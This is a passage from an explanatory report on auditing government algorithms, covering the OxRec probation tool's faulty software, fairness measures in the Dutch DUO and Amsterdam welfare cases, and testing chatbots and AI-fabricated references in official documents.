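The main legal disagreement was over whether OxRec is AI. The service argued that it isn't, because it doesn't keep learning while in use. The inspectorate replied that under the AI Act a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The test is whether the system infers from data how to produce its output, and OxRec's parameters came from Swedish records. The inspectorate didn't regard the three sexual-offence tools as AI, because people had devised their scoring rules.

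Bijlsma and colleagues agree that a system doesn't have to keep learning to count as AI, but they consider the inspectorate too certain about the rest. OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s in which people choose the variables and the computer only calculates their weights. The inspectorate relied on non-binding European Commission guidelines, and a stricter reading of "infer" could exclude OxRec. Bijlsma and colleagues also doubt the distinction between OxRec and the sexual-offence tools, since those tools come from statistical research too and the exception for human-made rules seems to be meant for simple software such as a database filter. A broad definition would bring much of the everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, while a narrow one would leave out scores that can affect a person's freedom. The Court of Justice of the European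 Union will eventually have to decide.

The audit's main findings don't depend on this dispute, because the swapped formulas are a fault whatever the tool is called. But the label had a practical effect, because the service had done nothing to prepare for the Act's high-risk duties. The label also makes the officers' independence legally important. The Act bans AI that predicts crime solely by profiling people, and the inspectorate considered OxRec lawful here only because an officer makes the final assessment.

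The inspectorate thought it "logical" for the service to repair the software as soon as possible, or suspend OxRec if that would take long. It worded this cautiously because it hadn't studied what suspension would do to the service's work, and the service had warned of serious disruption. It also made five formal recommendations:

- set up clear responsibility for developing, using and maintaining algorithms
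- validate the tools regularly on the people they are used for, and retrain OxRec
- verify that the software is correct, including after every change
- comply with the laws and guidelines that already apply
- report on progress every six months.

The service has since paused OxRec. The inspectorate didn't examine whether wrong scores had changed the advice officers gave, or how prosecutors and judges had used that advice. According to Struijs and Van Bruggen, nobody can establish whether the advice would have been different with correct scores, because it always rested on a human judgement that nobody can reconstruct. That is a good reason not to claim that OxRec wrongly kept anyone in prison or set anyone free. The service can, however, recalculate the scores wherever it still has the answers that officers entered.

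### How a published model stayed wrong for seven years

The published version of OxRec is about as transparent as a predictive tool can be. Anyone can read its formulas and parameters in a scientific journal article, and the calculation would fit in a spreadsheet. But the software that officers used wasn't public. It contained a different calculation, which readers of the article had no reason to suspect.

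The developers' test couldn't have revealed the faults either, because the developers calculated the risks themselves in a statistics program, using research data. Their results were about the model, but the service seems to have taken them as evidence that its tool worked.

The service could have found the swap in an afternoon by working out a few cases by hand and comparing the answers with the software's, but only if it picked the right cases. For a man who had spent three months in prison and didn't use drugs, the software gave the same answer as the published Dutch formula because two of its faults cancelled out. Short terms accounted for 76% of the prisoners in the Dutch test. A good set of test cases therefore includes at least one for every branch in the code and one for every possible answer.

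The wrong results also looked reasonable. Officers would have quickly noticed a risk of 140%, but they had no way to tell that 44% should have been 55%. Officers often don't find out whether the people they assess reoffend. If their own impression differed from the score, their training gave them a reason to think the impression was wrong.

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, and a member of parliament asked the minister, Dekker (2020), whether anyone had tested for that. The question was important, but it concerned the choice of variables, which people could debate using the published article alone. Lawyers and judges also saw the results. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention OxRec, but a judge sees only the percentage or the category.

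Nobody inside the service was responsible for checking. Knowledge of algorithms was scattered across the three organisations, which took advice on them case by case and had no schedule for testing them. A public register entry doesn't solve this problem. In mid-December 2025, five months after the boards had heard about the faults, the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* described the tool as "scientifically based", listed its status as "in use", and had an empty field for an impact assessment.

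### Auditing nine algorithms at once

While the inspectorate studied one service in depth, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) compared nine organisations. The auditors chose algorithms that were in use, had a large impact on people or businesses, and carried a high risk of careless use. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex systems. They then assessed all nine algorithms against the framework they had developed the year before.

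Three algorithms met all the basic requirements. One helps decide whether somebody is medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to number plates, and one checks whether benefit payments are correct. The other six failed for different reasons.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
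| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | No agreement with the outside supplier on who is responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photos | The office can't verify the algorithm itself; no agreement on responsibilities; no assessment of the effects on data protection |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses applications for COVID-19 support | Weak IT controls |
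| Benefits department | Awards housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

The most common problem, found in six of the nine organisations, was not knowing which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This is a serious gap, because someone with access could change a parameter without anyone finding out, but it doesn't mean the algorithm was making wrong decisions. "Six of nine failed" therefore describes how well the organisations controlled their algorithms. The result can't be extended to the whole government, because the auditors deliberately looked for risky systems.

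By comparing nine organisations, the auditors could see that outsourcing and access control were problems across government, which an investigation of one agency can't show. A broad audit may examine each system in less depth. If auditors had asked the probation service how it tested its software, they would have learned that the tests were inadequate, but they would have found the swapped formulas only by comparing the code with the article.

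The state secretary for digitisation promised to work on the shortcomings with the organisations and to inform parliament before the summer of 2022. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because it seemed to conflict with that promise. The court has since audited another police algorithm, iTrechter.

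### Who should do the audit?

No type of auditor is best in every respect. The table describes what is typical, and individual bodies can differ a lot.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Low: reports to the leadership of the same organisation | Wide and quick, including unpublished files | Knows the procedures; may need outside help with models |
| Inspectorate | Medium: outside the agency, but often part of the same ministry | Good within its own field, often including code | Knows the work being done; may be new to data science |
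| National audit office | High: the law protects it from the government | Broad legal powers, which agencies sometimes dispute | Strong on management, money and IT; varies for models |
| Outside researcher | High, unless they built the tool or need the agency's goodwill | Published material and whatever the agency shares | Often the strongest in statistics or law; may not know the daily work |

Several of these strengths and weaknesses appear in the OxRec case. Van Dijck was independent and spotted a real problem with the variables, but could judge only what was public. The Oxford researchers had the statistical skill and data on more than 15,000 people, but they were testing their own model at the request of the service that wanted to use it. In their 2016 article, they had complained that competing interests affected the research on other risk tools. Even so, they openly reported an unflattering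 result, the lower AUC, in their Dutch study.

The inspectorate had never investigated algorithms before, and it belongs to the justice ministry, which the service has asked to pay for the improvements. It still published severe criticism. Its advantage was that it could read the code, look at the officers' screens and question the people who maintained the system. In this case, that access mattered more than advanced statistics, which were not needed to compare 0.512 with 0.571.

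An agency can plan its checks around these differences. Its internal auditor is best placed to recalculate some cases after every software update, because nobody else is there often enough. Researchers who had no part in building the tool could compare its predictions with outcomes every few years. An inspectorate or audit office can then focus on checking whether the agency did these things and acted on the results, and repeat some of the calculations itself.

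### What a clean audit assures

If the inspectors had found that OxRec's software matched the published formulas exactly, a judge could have trusted that a figure of 55.5% was the model's correct output. But the model would still have had an AUC of 0.68, parameters based on data from Swedish prisons, and no field for psychosis.

The inspectors found no faults in the code of the three sexual-offence tools, but nobody appears to have tested two of them, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, on Dutch offenders. Researchers have tested the third, STATIC-99R, on Dutch data from 1995 to 2002, and it ranked offenders reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.74. They didn't check its calibration, so it is unclear whether the people it labels high-risk belong in that category. The word "high" can also mislead, because STATIC-99R applies it to a risk of 19.6%, while OxRec would label the same percentage "low" for general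 reoffending. Officers see only the category and the points for STATIC-99R, not the percentage, so they may not notice the difference.

The strength of a clean result also depends on how many cases the auditor checked. If an auditor recalculates 300 randomly chosen cases, there is about a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of all cases (1 − 0.99^300). At a benefits office with 10,000 applications a year, the same check could easily miss a fault affecting 20 or 30 of them. Choosing some cases deliberately, such as those involving back pay or unusual households, makes it easier to find faults that affect only small groups.

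An audit's result applies only to the version the auditor examined, as the agency was using it at the time. If the probation service corrects the formulas, the system will need a new check, even if the correction is only a few lines long, because the original swap was probably no longer.

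## Testing whether a system treats groups unequally

Correcting OxRec's formulas would make the software match the published model, but the model would still use a person's neighbourhood and income, which differ between ethnic groups. To find out whether a tool disadvantages one group, an auditor has to compare its results between groups and decide which differences matter.

### Discrimination without a protected variable

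An agency discriminates directly if it treats someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, sex or religion. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's tool used "non-Dutch nationality" as a risk criterion, which Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes as direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The EU's highest court found that a Spanish pension rule indirectly discriminated against women because it disadvantaged part-time workers, over 80% of whom were women.

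*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, states that leaving protected characteristics out of a tool is broadly enough to avoid direct discrimination. Some legal scholars argue that using certain proxies, which are variables statistically associated with a protected characteristic, can also be direct discrimination. Among Dutch students who received a grant for living away from home in 2014, 63.3% of those at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European migration background, compared with 13.2% at university. A tool that gives vocational students more points will therefore give students with that background more points on average, even if it has no data on anyone's origin.

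Removing one proxy may not help much, because others can carry the same information. Several weak proxies can also add up to a strong one. If the agency deletes the protected characteristic from its records as well, it can no longer measure unequal treatment.

A tool can also disadvantage a group by working less well for it. In 2022 the Dutch institute found that exam-monitoring software could discriminate indirectly if its face detection performed worse for students with darker skin. Poor data can have a similar effect. Data specialists told Weerts that small landlords and childminders often supply less reliable records than large organisations, so agencies may check the customers of these small providers more often.

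### Three measures that conflict

Auditors commonly compare three figures between groups. In the formulas, TP is the number of wrong cases the tool flags, FP the number of right cases it flags, and TN the number of right cases it leaves alone.

- share flagged = (TP + FP) / everyone in the group
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- share of flags that are correct = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 claimants. In group A, 10% of claims are wrong, and in group B, 5% are. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones.

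| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Right claims flagged | 900 | 950 |
| Share flagged | 17% | 13.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 30% |

The agency can correctly point out that an honest claimant has the same 10% risk of being flagged in either group. But group A can correctly object that the tool flags its members more often, and group B that 70% of the flags on its members are mistaken, compared with 53% in group A.

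No adjustment can make all three figures equal for both groups while the tool still flags some right claims. Suppose it flagged 1,000 people in each group, 400 of them correctly. Both groups would have the same share of people flagged and the same share of correct flags. But the tool would wrongly flag 600 of the 9,000 honest people in group A and 600 of the 9,500 in group B, so the false positive rates would be 6.7% and 6.3%. It would also catch 80% of the wrong claims in group B but only 40% in group A.

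The general reason follows from a short formula. Let *p* be the share of claims that are wrong, *t* the share of wrong claims the tool flags, and *f* the false positive rate. Then

correct flags / mistaken flags = (*t* / *f*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the ratio must differ too. The share flagged is *f* + *p* × (*t* − *f*), so it differs between the groups unless *t* equals *f*, in which case the tool is no better than chance.

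The agency could raise the threshold for group B until 47% of the flags in that group were correct, as in group A. If the tool still caught 60% of group B's wrong claims, its false positive rate for that group would have to fall to about 3.6%. Honest people in group A would then be almost three times as likely to face an investigation as those in group B. Separate thresholds would also make group membership part of the decision, which the law permits only in specific exceptions, such as some forms of positive action.

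### Who should choose the measure?

A data scientist can calculate all these figures but has no special authority to decide which group's objection matters most. Some of the organisations in Weerts's study use a ready-made decision tree to choose a measure. Weerts warns that they still have to explain why that measure suits their tool. Other organisations first describe the possible harm in plain language and then look for a number that measures it.

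The second approach makes the choice easier to discuss. If a flag leads to a home visit, the main harm is an investigation without cause, so the false positive rate is a natural measure. If the tool looks for people who are missing out on a benefit, the harm is being overlooked, so the agency should compare how often it misses eligible people in each group. AUC and calibration can help explain a difference, but neither directly shows who is disadvantaged.

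As with the threshold, the agency's leadership should make this choice before seeing the results. Leaders should also hear from the people the tool will score. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients that calls for vulnerable groups to take part in developing such systems. Publishing the other measures too would let outsiders challenge the choice.

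### The Dutch student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a scoring formula to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from their parents but might still be living at home. Younger students and those registered close to their parents got more points. DUO then multiplied the points by a factor for the type of education, from 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels to 0.8 for university. A student at the lowest vocational levels could therefore score 50% more than a university student of the same age who was registered at the same distance from their parents. Staff chose whom to check from the resulting list, usually with a home visit. They were instructed, for instance, to prioritize students living with relatives and exclude those in student housing.

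In June 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented against DUO had a migration background. This was a good reason to investigate, but the figure couldn't show how DUO chose which students to check, since few of the students it checked would have hired a lawyer.

DUO didn't record students' origin. PwC, a consultancy working for the education ministry, therefore used the share of people with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood, as the minister explained in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024). At DUO's request, Statistics Netherlands then linked its own data on origin to DUO's records, according to the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). Statistics Netherlands gave the researchers only totals for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, so they never saw an individual's background.

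DUO had hired Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation, for the investigation. The organisation's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to compare the groups at each step. The table shows how much more likely each result was in 2014 for students with a non-European migration background than for students of Dutch origin.

| Step | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|
| The formula rated the student high-risk | 2.0 times |
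| Staff selected the student for a check | 6.2 times |
| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

DUO selected 2,810 of about 248,650 grant recipients that year. The figures imply that it selected roughly 3.2% of students with a non-European background and 0.5% of those of Dutch origin.

Testing the formula alone would have missed most of the difference. Even among students the formula rated high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced. The instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student housing, but the study didn't examine the cause.

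The 2019 figures are a stronger warning. Students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating (0.9 times as likely). Many were in an "unknown" category because DUO had no address for their parents. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

The measures also seem to conflict here. If the 6.2 and 3.0 both compare shares of all grant recipients, a visit to a student with a non-European background was less likely to be unfounded than a visit to a student of Dutch origin. An agency that looked only at the share of correct selections could have concluded that it was being too lenient with the first group. But inspectors visited many more students in that group who had done nothing wrong.

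The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation. In October that year, a district court annulled a decision to withdraw a student's grant because DUO had used a discriminatory risk profile to select the student.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to prevent discrimination before using its welfare model, Smart Check. The model picked out applications that might need further investigation, and the city wanted it to be less biased than city staff and lead to fewer investigations. The model used 15 variables, none of them a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnicity, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

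Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an independent analysis by investigative journalists. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust these figures, and the city couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier results exactly. The first version of the model gave the following results.

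| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| Mistaken flags as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the share of flags that were correct. These figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applications in the data counted as worth investigating. Because these rates differ, the measures could not all have been equal for both groups.

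The city chose the last measure in the table, the "false positive share", because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure divides the number of mistaken flags by the number of people in the group, whereas the false positive rate divides it by only the number whose applications were in order. In the invented example, the false positive share would be 9% for group A and 9.5% for group B, so group B would appear worse off even though people whose applications are in order face the same risk of being flagged in both groups.

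To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applications that hadn't deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model could learn between risk and proxies for nationality.

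In tests on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, which had no consequences for the applicants, the original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. After reweighting, the false positive shares were almost equal, but the gap in the share of correct flags grew. The original model also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew too.

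A better tool can narrow several gaps between groups at once, although the measures can't all be equal across groups. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes further than the mathematics supports when it concludes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. If a tool caught only 40% of the wrong claims in group B, 17% of its flags there would be correct. Improving it to catch 80%, as it does in group A, would close the gap in missed errors and raise the share of correct flags to 30%, closer to group A's 47%.

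The city then used the reweighted model on all incoming applications in a live pilot from June to August 2023. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the chance that an investigation was worthwhile barely changed. The city announced in November that it was shelving the pilot.

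The model's threshold may explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while staff normally flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients, so a threshold suited to the training data would flag too many people. Raising the threshold could have solved that problem, but Lighthouse Reports had no comparable explanation for the reversal. The city also couldn't compare the model with its staff during the pilot, because the model had completely replaced the staff's first check.

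The public Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use. It still presents more equal treatment as one of the model's advantages and doesn't mention the pilot's results.

### Testing without data on ethnicity

Most agencies don't know their claimants' ethnicity. The GDPR forbids processing such data, with limited exceptions, while data on age and sex are easier to use. One exception is explicit consent, but it must be freely given, and someone who depends on a benefit may not feel free to refuse. Those who refuse may also differ from those who agree, which would distort the results. Another exception covers substantial public interest, but it needs a basis in law, and Weerts found no general Dutch law that allows agencies to use it to test for discrimination. The AI Act's exception for detecting bias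 is also narrow.

The DUO investigation shows that a statistics office can instead link the data and return totals, so the agency never learns anyone's origin. The categories are still imperfect because Statistics Netherlands defines origin by where students and their parents were born. Grandchildren of immigrants therefore counted as Dutch, although an official might treat them differently because of their name or appearance.

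Estimating people's origin is easier but less reliable. When the minister compared PwC's neighbourhood estimates with the later analysis, the bias appeared stronger than PwC had estimated. Errors in the estimates could explain this, because putting some people in the wrong group makes the groups look more alike.

An auditor can also search for unequal results without data on origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used software to divide the 2014 students into clusters with similar characteristics and different rates of high-risk ratings. It held back 20% of the data to check that the differences weren't due to chance. In one cluster, mostly vocational students living near their parents, DUO's formula had rated 50% high-risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. The paper then used the official totals to estimate that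 41% of that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others.

The clusters alone would not have revealed this link. They also added little to what anyone could see in DUO's formula, which gave extra points for vocational education and living near one's parents. The method could be more useful for a model whose effects are hard to work out from its rules.

### Small groups and unreliable labels

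Even with data on origin, a group may be too small to support a firm conclusion. Suppose an agency has records of 60 people from a small minority whose claims were correct, and the tool flagged nine of them. The false positive rate is 15%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 26%. If the rate for everyone else is 10%, the agency can't tell whether the tool wrongly flags the minority slightly less often than others or more than twice as often. It shouldn't report that it found no discrimination when it had too little data to detect any.

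Comparing many small groups can make chance differences look real. An agency that compares 20 nationalities with the rest at the usual 5% significance level can expect about one "significant" difference by chance. With very large groups, even a difference of 0.1 percentage points can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing which claims were actually wrong. Holstege and colleagues compared high-risk ratings instead, because DUO had established the truth for only 3,179 students in their data. Records of past checks are a poor substitute for the truth because they also reflect whom officials chose to check.

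Suppose 5% of claims are wrong in each of two groups of 10,000 people. Officials check 1,000 people in the first group and find 50 wrong claims, and check 200 in the second and find 10. The records contain five times as many wrong claims from the first group, although the error rate is the same in both. A model that is trained on these records and treats every unchecked claim as correct will send officials back to the first group.

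*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes the same risk in policing, where officers record more crime in the places they patrol most. In the DUO case, Algorithm Audit calls this a magnifying-glass effect. Algorithm Audit could not establish whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because DUO's random samples were too small. A large enough random sample would solve this problem, but some of the specialists Weerts interviewed said inspectors see little point in checking people who have probably done nothing wrong.

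Labels can also reflect officials' prejudices. In the 1980s a British medical school trained a program on its earlier admissions decisions, and the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff apparently had. Amsterdam acknowledged that its labels for past investigations were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had too readily labelled non-Dutch applications as suspicious, some mistaken flags would have counted as correct. The measured false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would then be too low, and a fairness test using the same labels would not reveal the error.

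### When is a difference justified?

A difference between groups is evidence of indirect discrimination, but a court still has to decide whether the agency can justify it. A breast cancer programme that invites far more women than men treats the sexes differently for an obvious medical reason. A fraud tool has to be necessary and proportionate, and fairness measures can't determine whether finding more misuse justifies the burden on one group.

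Statisticians can help test an explanation for a difference. In an example from Weerts, an employer selects 60% of male applicants but only 33% of women. Among applicants with a lot of experience, it selects 80% of both men and women, so experience explains much of the gap. But the auditor also has to ask whether the explanation is fair. For example, comparing only DUO students in the same risk category would remove the effect of the formula, which was part of the problem.

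DUO had little justification for its formula. The Dutch data protection authority found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification, according to DataGuidance. In another answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the government accepted that type of education had too little relevance to misuse to justify including it in the formula. The government added that Dutch equal treatment law doesn't protect people on the basis of their type of education. Amnesty International argues that human rights law also covers a person's social and economic position, and that DUO therefore discriminated against students for being in vocational education, whatever their origin.

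How much justification an agency needs for treating groups differently depends partly on the characteristic that distinguishes them. The European Court of Human Rights requires "very weighty reasons" for differences based on race, and Amnesty International concludes that a neutral-looking criterion with unequal effects by race will almost always be discriminatory. The highest Dutch court for benefits cases was more open to risk profiles in 2015, when it allowed municipalities to use them to check benefit claims, citing efficiency, cost savings and the importance of preventing misuse. A risk profile can therefore be lawful, but an agency can't assume that efficiency alone will justify it.

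### Repair the model or abandon it?

Two people who worked with Amsterdam drew opposite conclusions from its Smart Check model, according to *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025). De Koning, who worked on the project, considered the model a step towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, saw a risk to people's rights that no technical adjustment could remove. De Zwart objected partly to the model's purpose, and better error rates would not resolve that objection.

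One argument for repairing a biased model is that officials are biased too. Before Smart Check, Amsterdam's staff wrongly investigated women more often than men, and at DUO, manual selection increased the inequality the formula had created. Another is that engineers can test a corrected model on thousands of old cases before it affects anyone, which is harder to do with officials' habits. The argument against repair is that it can fail when the model is used on new applicants, as it did in Amsterdam, and people bear the consequences until the agency discovers the failure.

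Amnesty International wants the law to prohibit risk profiling unless an agency can guarantee that the profiling doesn't discriminate and has safeguards for other rights. No test can literally guarantee the absence of discrimination, especially for small groups. But the proposal would make the agency prove its case before it starts profiling, whereas DUO used its formula for over ten years without properly investigating signs of discrimination. The Dutch government announced plans to develop a new risk-based system for the grant checks.

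Repairing a tool makes the most sense when the agency knows what causes the inequality and the tool clearly works better than the alternatives. If one proxy causes most of the inequality and contributes little to finding errors, removing it is an easy decision. Smart Check didn't meet this standard, because it increased the number of investigations without making them noticeably more accurate. The city could justify stopping it without deciding which definition of fairness was right.

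An agency that abandons a model can select people for checks at random instead of going back to officials' own selections. DUO did this with students after the minister halted its risk profiling in 2023. Random checks also provide the less biased labels that an agency would need to test a new model.

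## Overseeing chatbots, general-purpose models and agents

DUO's formula gave each student a score, so investigators could count the high scores in each group, but a chatbot answers in sentences. Suppose the benefits office builds a chatbot on a general-purpose language model from an outside supplier. The cleaner asks it whether someone who received €1,620 last month, including €400 in back pay, can claim. The correct answer is yes, because the €1,400 limit applies only to regular income. The chatbot might say yes, say no, or state the limit correctly without mentioning one-off payments. In the last case, the cleaner would probably give up on claiming, even though every word was true. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the cleaner could ask the same question twice and get different answers.

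The office therefore has no fixed list of outputs to count and no single error rate. If staff also use the model to summarise files, they can learn little about the quality of its summaries from how well it has answered claimants' questions. The supplier can also replace the model even if the office changes nothing. The office still has to carry out the usual oversight tasks, but in different ways.

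| Task | Flagging tool | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Choose acceptable error rates | Write a marking guide for each use |
| Testing | Run each old case once | Ask each question several times, in different wordings |
| Keeping evidence | Store the inputs, version and score | Store the question, the office's instructions to the model, the version, the source passages and the full answer |
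| Monitoring | Count flags and check outcomes | Grade a random sample of real conversations |
| After an update | Recalculate known cases | Repeat the whole test and read every answer that got worse |

### Testing and sampling free text

For the chatbot, the office could collect 500 real questions from claimants and have specialists in benefits law write reference answers. The marking guide might require any answer to the cleaner to mention one-off payments, and treat an answer that gives only the limit as misleading. Two people should first mark the same 50 chatbot answers separately. If they disagree about ten of them, the guide is too vague, and the error rate will depend on who does the marking.

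Asking each question once isn't enough. If the chatbot gets a question right 90% of the time, a single try will probably miss the error, while ten tries have a 65% chance of producing at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.9^10). But thirty questions asked ten times each still cover only 30 situations, so the office can't treat the 300 answers as 300 independent pieces of evidence.

A test set also contains only the questions somebody thought to include, so staff need to grade real conversations too. Suppose the chatbot answers a million questions a year, and graders find no errors in 300 answers chosen at random. As with an audit of 300 cases, the error rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 wrong answers a year. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, graders would have to read about 3,000 answers without finding an error. At ten minutes an answer, that would take 500 hours instead of 50.

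The limit is much looser for any single topic. If one question in ten concerns objections and deadlines, only about 30 of the 300 sampled answers will cover them, and finding no errors in 30 answers is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. A claimant who is given the wrong deadline can lose the right to appeal, which is more serious than a trip wasted because of a wrong opening time. The office should therefore sample more heavily from the conversations where mistakes do the most harm.

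### When the supplier changes the model

Many public tools depend on a company's model even when civil servants built the rest. The British government's Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. A test of Consult covers that model together with the government's instructions and software. If either changes, somebody has to test the combination again.

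An agency can often pin the model version, so the service keeps using one named version until the agency chooses another. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so pinning only gives the agency more time for testing. Unless the supplier offers attestation or something similar, the agency also has to trust the supplier about which version is running.

Suppose the old version answers 460 of the office's 500 test questions correctly and the new one 470. The improvement could easily be chance, and the totals don't show how many answers changed. The new version might have corrected 35 wrong answers but introduced 25 new errors. If most of those errors concern self-employed people, the office would be raising its average while misinforming one group. Someone has to read those 25 answers before the office switches.

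The office can also cause such changes itself by rewording its instructions to the model or adding documents for it to search. When parliament raises the income limit, answers based on the old limit become wrong, including the reference answers in the test set.

### Canada's tax chatbot

The Canada Revenue Agency launched a chatbot called Charlie in February 2020. More than five years later, the national auditor asked it six tax questions and got accurate answers to two, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). The agency had warned users at launch that Charlie was still "learning", but that warning didn't measure its accuracy, and the figure that embarrassed the agency came from an outside auditor.

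With only six questions, Charlie's true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 10% to 70%, even if the questions were a random sample. Other public AI tools answered five of the six correctly, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*, but their true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the test can't firmly establish that they were better. Charlie's result was still enough to justify a larger test, since even 70% accuracy would be poor for tax advice.

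The result also doesn't apply to the current chatbot. As the journalist Escoto pointed out, the Charlie that the auditors questioned followed written rules. The agency replaced it with a generative version in November 2025. The agency reported about 90% accuracy in tests before the release, but nobody had yet confirmed the figure with real users. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a briefing for members of parliament, the generative chatbot was about to draw on over 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000. A test set written for the original pages would have left about two-thirds of the larger set untested.

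The agency's human staff did badly too. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres* reports that staff accurately answered only 17% of general questions about individual taxes and just over 54% of those about business taxes or benefits. Accuracy made up less than 9% of a staff member's performance score. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the chatbot and the staff, but these figures suggest that having everyone phone the staff instead would not have solved the problem.

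### Invented references in official documents

On 10 April 2026 South Africa published a draft national AI policy for public comment. At least six of its 67 references were to works that don't exist. The draft had gone through internal review, and the Cabinet had approved it. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, the organisation Article One wrote to the minister about problems with the draft on 24 April, and the news outlet News24 reported the false references at about the same time. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), Malatsi called unverified AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation".

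Two officials later acknowledged that they had used ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. The department also mentioned a translated document from Chile as a possible source of the references. In *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, Schutters (2026) reports that the minister, Malatsi, has since called the feedback on the drafts "very, very robust". Malatsi also admitted that nobody had examined the reference list, according to *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (Whitehead, 2026). Reviewers can debate a policy's content thoroughly and still assume that its sources exist.

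In a second, worse case, News24 found that 102 of the 148 references in a Department of Home Affairs white paper on immigration were fake, allAfrica reported. The Cabinet had approved this document too, according to TechCentral (2026), and journalists again found errors the government had missed. The department hired two law firms, partly to check every policy document it had written since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

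A reviewer who looked up three of the white paper's references at random would have had a 97% chance of finding a fake. The AI policy needed a more thorough check. If exactly six of its 67 references were false, a reviewer who looked up ten at random would have had a 36% chance of missing them all. Checking all of them at ten minutes each would have taken about 11 hours, which is little work for a national policy.

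The reviewer has to find the cited work itself, because invented references often combine real names with titles that don't exist. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how the consultancy's health report for a Canadian province cited fake studies under real researchers' names. Even a genuine source may not support the sentence that cites it, so for important claims someone has to read the passage.

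South Africa's communications department now plans to require staff to disclose their use of AI, but it also wants checks that work when staff don't disclose it. Those checks matter more than disclosure because managers often don't know who uses these tools. Even the US government's AI inventory no longer shows where within an agency staff use AI office assistants. Checking every reference works for finding fabricated ones, whether AI, a consultant or an official made them up.

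### Which actions an agent may take

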